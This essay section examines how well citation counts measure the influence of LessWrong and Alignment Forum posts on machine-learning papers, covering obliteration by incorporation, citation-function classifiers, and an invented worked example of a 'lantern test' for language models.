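Obliteration can also be too easy an explanation for missing citations. Garfield, Malin and Small argued that even after obliteration, people can link important ideas to works that were once highly cited. Citations to a forgotten source should therefore rise and then fall. Merton suspected that obliteration had hidden his own early contribution to the focus group, but citations to that work look more like those of a neglected work that researchers later rediscovered.

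Obliteration is easiest to measure when an idea has a distinctive name. *Assessing Obliteration by Incorporation* (2012) used 1,040 articles that contain some form of the phrase "evolutionarily stable strategies", a concept associated with a few well-known publications by the biologist John Maynard Smith. An article that uses the phrase without citing any of those publications is a possible case of obliteration. A researcher can check the article's database record or, more slowly, read the citations in the full text. Reading the full text seems safer, because an author might cite Maynard Smith for something else.

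The same method would work for "mesa-optimization". Someone could find every paper that uses the term and calculate the share that cites any version of "Risks from Learned Optimization". If the share fell while use of the term grew, that would be good evidence of obliteration.

### What authors use a reference for

Even an accurate citation may reflect little intellectual influence. Tahamtan and Bornmann (2019), in *What Do Citation Counts Measure?*, reviewed 41 studies from 2006 to 2018 and concluded that only a small percentage of citations are influential. *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* reports that 54% of citations had little or no influence on the citing authors. Citations to the most highly cited papers were two to three times as likely to reflect substantial influence.

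The share of references judged perfunctory depends heavily on who judges them and which categories they use. In 1975, Moravcsik and Murugesan judged 41% of the references in 30 theoretical physics articles to be perfunctory. In the same year, Chubin and Moitra applied their own categories to 43 physics articles and put the share at 20%.

Authors seem to distinguish consistently between their references. In *The Psychology of Referencing in Psychology Journal Articles*, 49 psychologists rated the importance of every reference in a paper of their own. They gave higher ratings to references that supplied a concept or justified a method than to those for general background, limitations or future research. The location, length and frequency of a citation helped predict its importance, but less so for self-citations. This complicates the use of these measures on forum references, many of which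 may be to the authors' own posts.

A single reference for a method can show more intellectual dependence than ten in an introduction. Imagine a paper that cites ten forum posts in one sentence about growing concern over AI, and takes the procedure for its main experiment from an eleventh. Without the ten posts, the introduction would have been shorter, but without the eleventh, the experiment would have been different or perhaps never run. Counting references would give the ten posts ten times as much weight as the eleventh, although nearly all of the paper's dependence on the forum is on the eleventh.

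Researchers try to capture this difference by sorting citations by function. *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (2025) tests language models on sorting citations into three classes: background information, use of a method or tool, and comparison of results. The model reads a passage with one citation tagged and assigns it exactly one class. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) uses a model to judge whether a citation supports the citing paper's approach, contrasts with it, or only mentions the earlier work. The model also rates its confidence as high, medium or low.

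These schemes would probably understate how much papers depend on the forums. In *Citing Less Critically*, citations for background or definitions normally count as mentions, the weakest class, so a paper's citation for the definition of mesa-optimization could be placed there even if the paper took its entire subject from that definition. The "contrasting" class includes both findings that the authors dispute and earlier methods that they improve on, and a paper may depend more on the method it improves than on anything else it cites. Even criticism shows some dependence, because a rebuttal takes its subject from the work it rebuts. A study of forum references would need a separate class for posts that supplied a concept or a problem.

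A 2006 study by Teufel and colleagues, which Tahamtan and Bornmann review, tested software for sorting citations on 2,829 citations in 116 computational linguistics papers. The software was at least 75% accurate for a citation's function and 83% for whether it was positive, neutral or negative. These figures are too old to apply to current language models, so anyone who uses such a model to sort forum references should first check a sample of its labels by hand.

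Errors matter more when the important class is small. Say that 100 out of 1,000 forum citations supply a method. A classifier that finds 75% of these and wrongly adds 10% of the other 900 would report 165 (75 + 90), and more than half of them would be wrong. Someone who has measured both error rates by hand can still recover the true share:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{reported share} - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.165 - 0.10}{0.75 - 0.10} = 0.10$$

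Here *s* is the share of method citations that the classifier finds, and *f* is the share of other citations that it mislabels as method citations. The correction gives the right total but doesn't identify which of the 165 are really method citations, so it is useful for describing a whole field but not for tracing one idea.

### One forum idea in a hundred papers

In an invented example, a LessWrong post from March 2021 introduces a new test for language models called the "lantern test". The tester gives a model the same task twice, once with a hint that someone is watching, and compares the results. By 2026, 100 machine-learning papers have used a test like this, but only four of them cite the post.

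One possibility is that a robotics group that had never seen the forum independently came up with the same test and published it in September 2021, that the other papers followed that group, and that four authors later came across the post and cited it out of courtesy. In that case, nearly all of the 100 papers would exist without the post. Merton regarded independent discoveries as a normal result of how science works. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that research communities working in parallel may "rediscover" each other's concepts without citing them.

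Another possibility is that the post's author turned it into a preprint in 2022. Four papers cite the post and the other 96 cite the preprint. All 100 owe something to the post, because without it they would probably have been different or come later.

The third possibility is that people forgot the source. The first four papers to use the test all cited the post. A popular collection of evaluation software then included the test, and the next 96 papers cited the software or nothing. Many of their authors have never heard of the post, but the papers depend on it as much as if they had cited the preprint.

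If these histories seemed equally likely at first, and each would have led to about four citations, then finding four citations leaves them equally likely. Other evidence is needed. For example, 60 of the papers might use the name "lantern test". Suppose that the chance of this is 2% if the robotics group had the idea independently, 80% if the papers followed the preprint, and 70% if people forgot the source. By Bayes' rule, the probability of independent discovery falls from a third to

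$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.80 + 0.70} \approx 1\%$$

The probability of the preprint history rises to 53% and that of the forgotten source to 46%. The shared name almost rules out independent discovery but barely helps to distinguish the other two. Checking whether the reference lists frequently cite the preprint would quickly settle which is right.

Several kinds of evidence can separate the three histories:

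| Evidence | Independent discovery | Later preprint | Forgotten source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Most papers follow the robotics group's publication | Most papers follow the preprint | Use of the test keeps growing after citations of the post stop |
| Distinctive term | Most papers use another name | Most papers use the post's name | Most papers use the post's name |
| Shared authors | The post and the robotics paper have none | The post and the preprint have the same author | Only the earliest papers are likely to have a link |
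| Acknowledgements | The robotics group thanks nobody from the forum | The preprint thanks people who commented on the post | Only the earliest papers mention the forum |
| Interviews | Authors name the robotics group | Authors name the preprint, and its author names the post | Authors describe the test as standard practice |

Dates can rule out influence, since a paper can't depend on a post that appeared after it was finished. They can also help show the most a post could have mattered. If the robotics group worked independently, the test would have been public by September 2021 even without the post, so the post gave other researchers at most a six-month head start.

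Distinctive terms are probably the best evidence of intellectual dependence that software can collect on a large scale. They can still mislead, because researchers sometimes adopt a forum's catchy name for something they were already doing.

If a post and a later paper share an author, that person had the opportunity to carry an idea from one to the other. Acknowledgements are more specific. In their preprint, for example, Bowkis and colleagues thank several people whose forum posts they cite. But authors acknowledge people selectively, as they do funders, so a missing name is only weak evidence that someone had no influence.

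Interviews can reveal influences that left no written record. The MacRobertses went further and recommended observing scientists at work, reading their notebooks and noting what they read. This would be too slow for 100 papers but manageable for five or six. Nicolaisen cautions that people are often only partly aware of why a source seemed relevant to them. An author who has read the Alignment Forum for years may sincerely say that an idea was obvious. Interviewers would therefore do better to ask for drafts, old messages and reading lists as well as recollections.

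A real set of 100 papers would probably contain all three histories. For example, the robotics group might account for 30 papers, the preprint for 45 and forgetting for 21, with the other four citing the post directly. In that case, 70 of the papers would depend on the post, but finding this out would require tracing them one by one.

### A community that produces posts and papers

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) approached the same question through a qualitative study instead of citation counts. They studied AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning one with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge, and asked how its social, intellectual and organisational practices sustain it. The study describes in detail what people in the community do and the ideas they share.

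Their four "sites", or areas of activity, were online community-building (web forums and career advice), AI forecasting, safety research papers and prize competitions. They describe these sites as reinforcing each other. An early talk on the research, given at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, also covered a second project on the everyday work of alignment researchers.

A hypothetical student illustrates how papers and forums influence each other. She joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence* and finds online forums about the future of AI. The discussions persuade her to work on AI risk, and she joins a technology company that builds language models. In her spare time, she reads research papers posted on the forums. Ahmed and colleagues say this story is close to a real path into the field.

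If the student later writes a paper, the forums may have strongly influenced her choice of subject even if she cites no forum posts. She may also cite a machine-learning paper that she found through a forum link, and the citation will look like ordinary academic influence. Counting references would miss the forums' influence in both cases. Identifying this way that ideas could spread without citations is a strength of the study.

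The study can't establish how many people follow this route. It describes one community in depth, so it doesn't include, for example, researchers who came to the same subject through computer security. It would also take more evidence to show that people who followed this route would have worked on something else without the forums. Transformer similarly describes researchers who built an intellectual ecosystem outside academia, but notes that neural networks, backpropagation and reinforcement learning all came from universities. The forums' ideas about AI depend heavily on that work.

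The opposing argument, that AI safety continues older safety engineering, has a similar weakness. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compare each of the four groups of terms in their review with an established discipline. They liken safe reinforcement learning to control theory, supervised learning to reliability engineering, and attacks and defences to cybersecurity. The group on human and social concerns, they say, shares the aim of technological safety in general, which is to protect people from harm.

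These are good comparisons, but similarities between two fields don't show that one grew out of the other. Control engineers and AI researchers may both care about stability because one group learned from the other, or because both build systems that can go wrong. Proving that AI safety grew out of control theory would take the same kinds of evidence as proving that it grew out of LessWrong.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition of AI safety as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They argue that this conflicts with some of the ways safety researchers and organisations talk about their work. Under that definition, the field includes thousands of papers on noisy data and adversarial examples, and the forums can have inspired only a small part of it. If AI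 safety mainly means preventing catastrophe from highly capable systems, the forums' share is likely to be much larger.

Origins also differ by subject. Well-known papers on inverse reinforcement learning appeared before LessWrong existed, and research on adversarial examples began with image classifiers. The engineering view is much more convincing for these subjects. Ahmed and colleagues' account fits better for gradient hacking, a term that comes from a forum post. It is harder to tell which account fits interpretability and red-teaming, which matter more for the dispute because they have many more papers.

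### What a high, low or falling count would support

A high count of forum references in machine-learning papers would be strong evidence that the authors know of the posts and moderate evidence that their work depends on them. If Gilbert is right, authors gain little with conference reviewers by citing a forum post, so those who cite one probably have another reason. That argument is weaker for authors who belong to the forums' community, because they may be citing friends, colleagues or themselves.

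A hypothetical example shows how much the count of papers citing forum posts might shrink. Suppose 700 of the 2,328 safety papers in the AI Safety Research Tracker cited a forum post, but 500 of these had an author who also wrote for the forums. That would leave 200 papers by outsiders. If each cited one post, and 54% of those citations reflected little or no influence on the paper, about 92 papers would remain. This would still be a substantial finding, and much better evidence of the forums' reach than the original 700.

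A low citation count would show that authors rarely acknowledge forum posts, but on its own it would be weak evidence against intellectual dependence. The lantern test could have the same four citations whether the 100 papers depended on it entirely or not at all. The evidence would be fairly strong if researchers also found few references to preprints of forum posts, few distinctive forum terms and few shared authors. Even then, these checks could miss a general outlook that people absorbed from the forums and never cited.

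A falling count is the hardest to interpret. Suppose that 15 papers cite a particular post in 2022 and only six do in 2026. The same fall could come from any of these situations:

| Situation | Papers using the idea | Papers citing the post | Papers citing any version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| 2026, if researchers lost interest | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 2026, if they now cite a preprint | 200 | 6 | 180 |
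| 2026, if they no longer name the source | 200 | 6 | 10 |

In two of the three cases for 2026, the idea is ten times as popular as before, so the fall from 15 to six is almost no evidence that the forum's influence has declined. Counting the papers that use the idea would distinguish lost interest from the other two cases, and counting the papers that cite any version of it would show whether people still credit its source.
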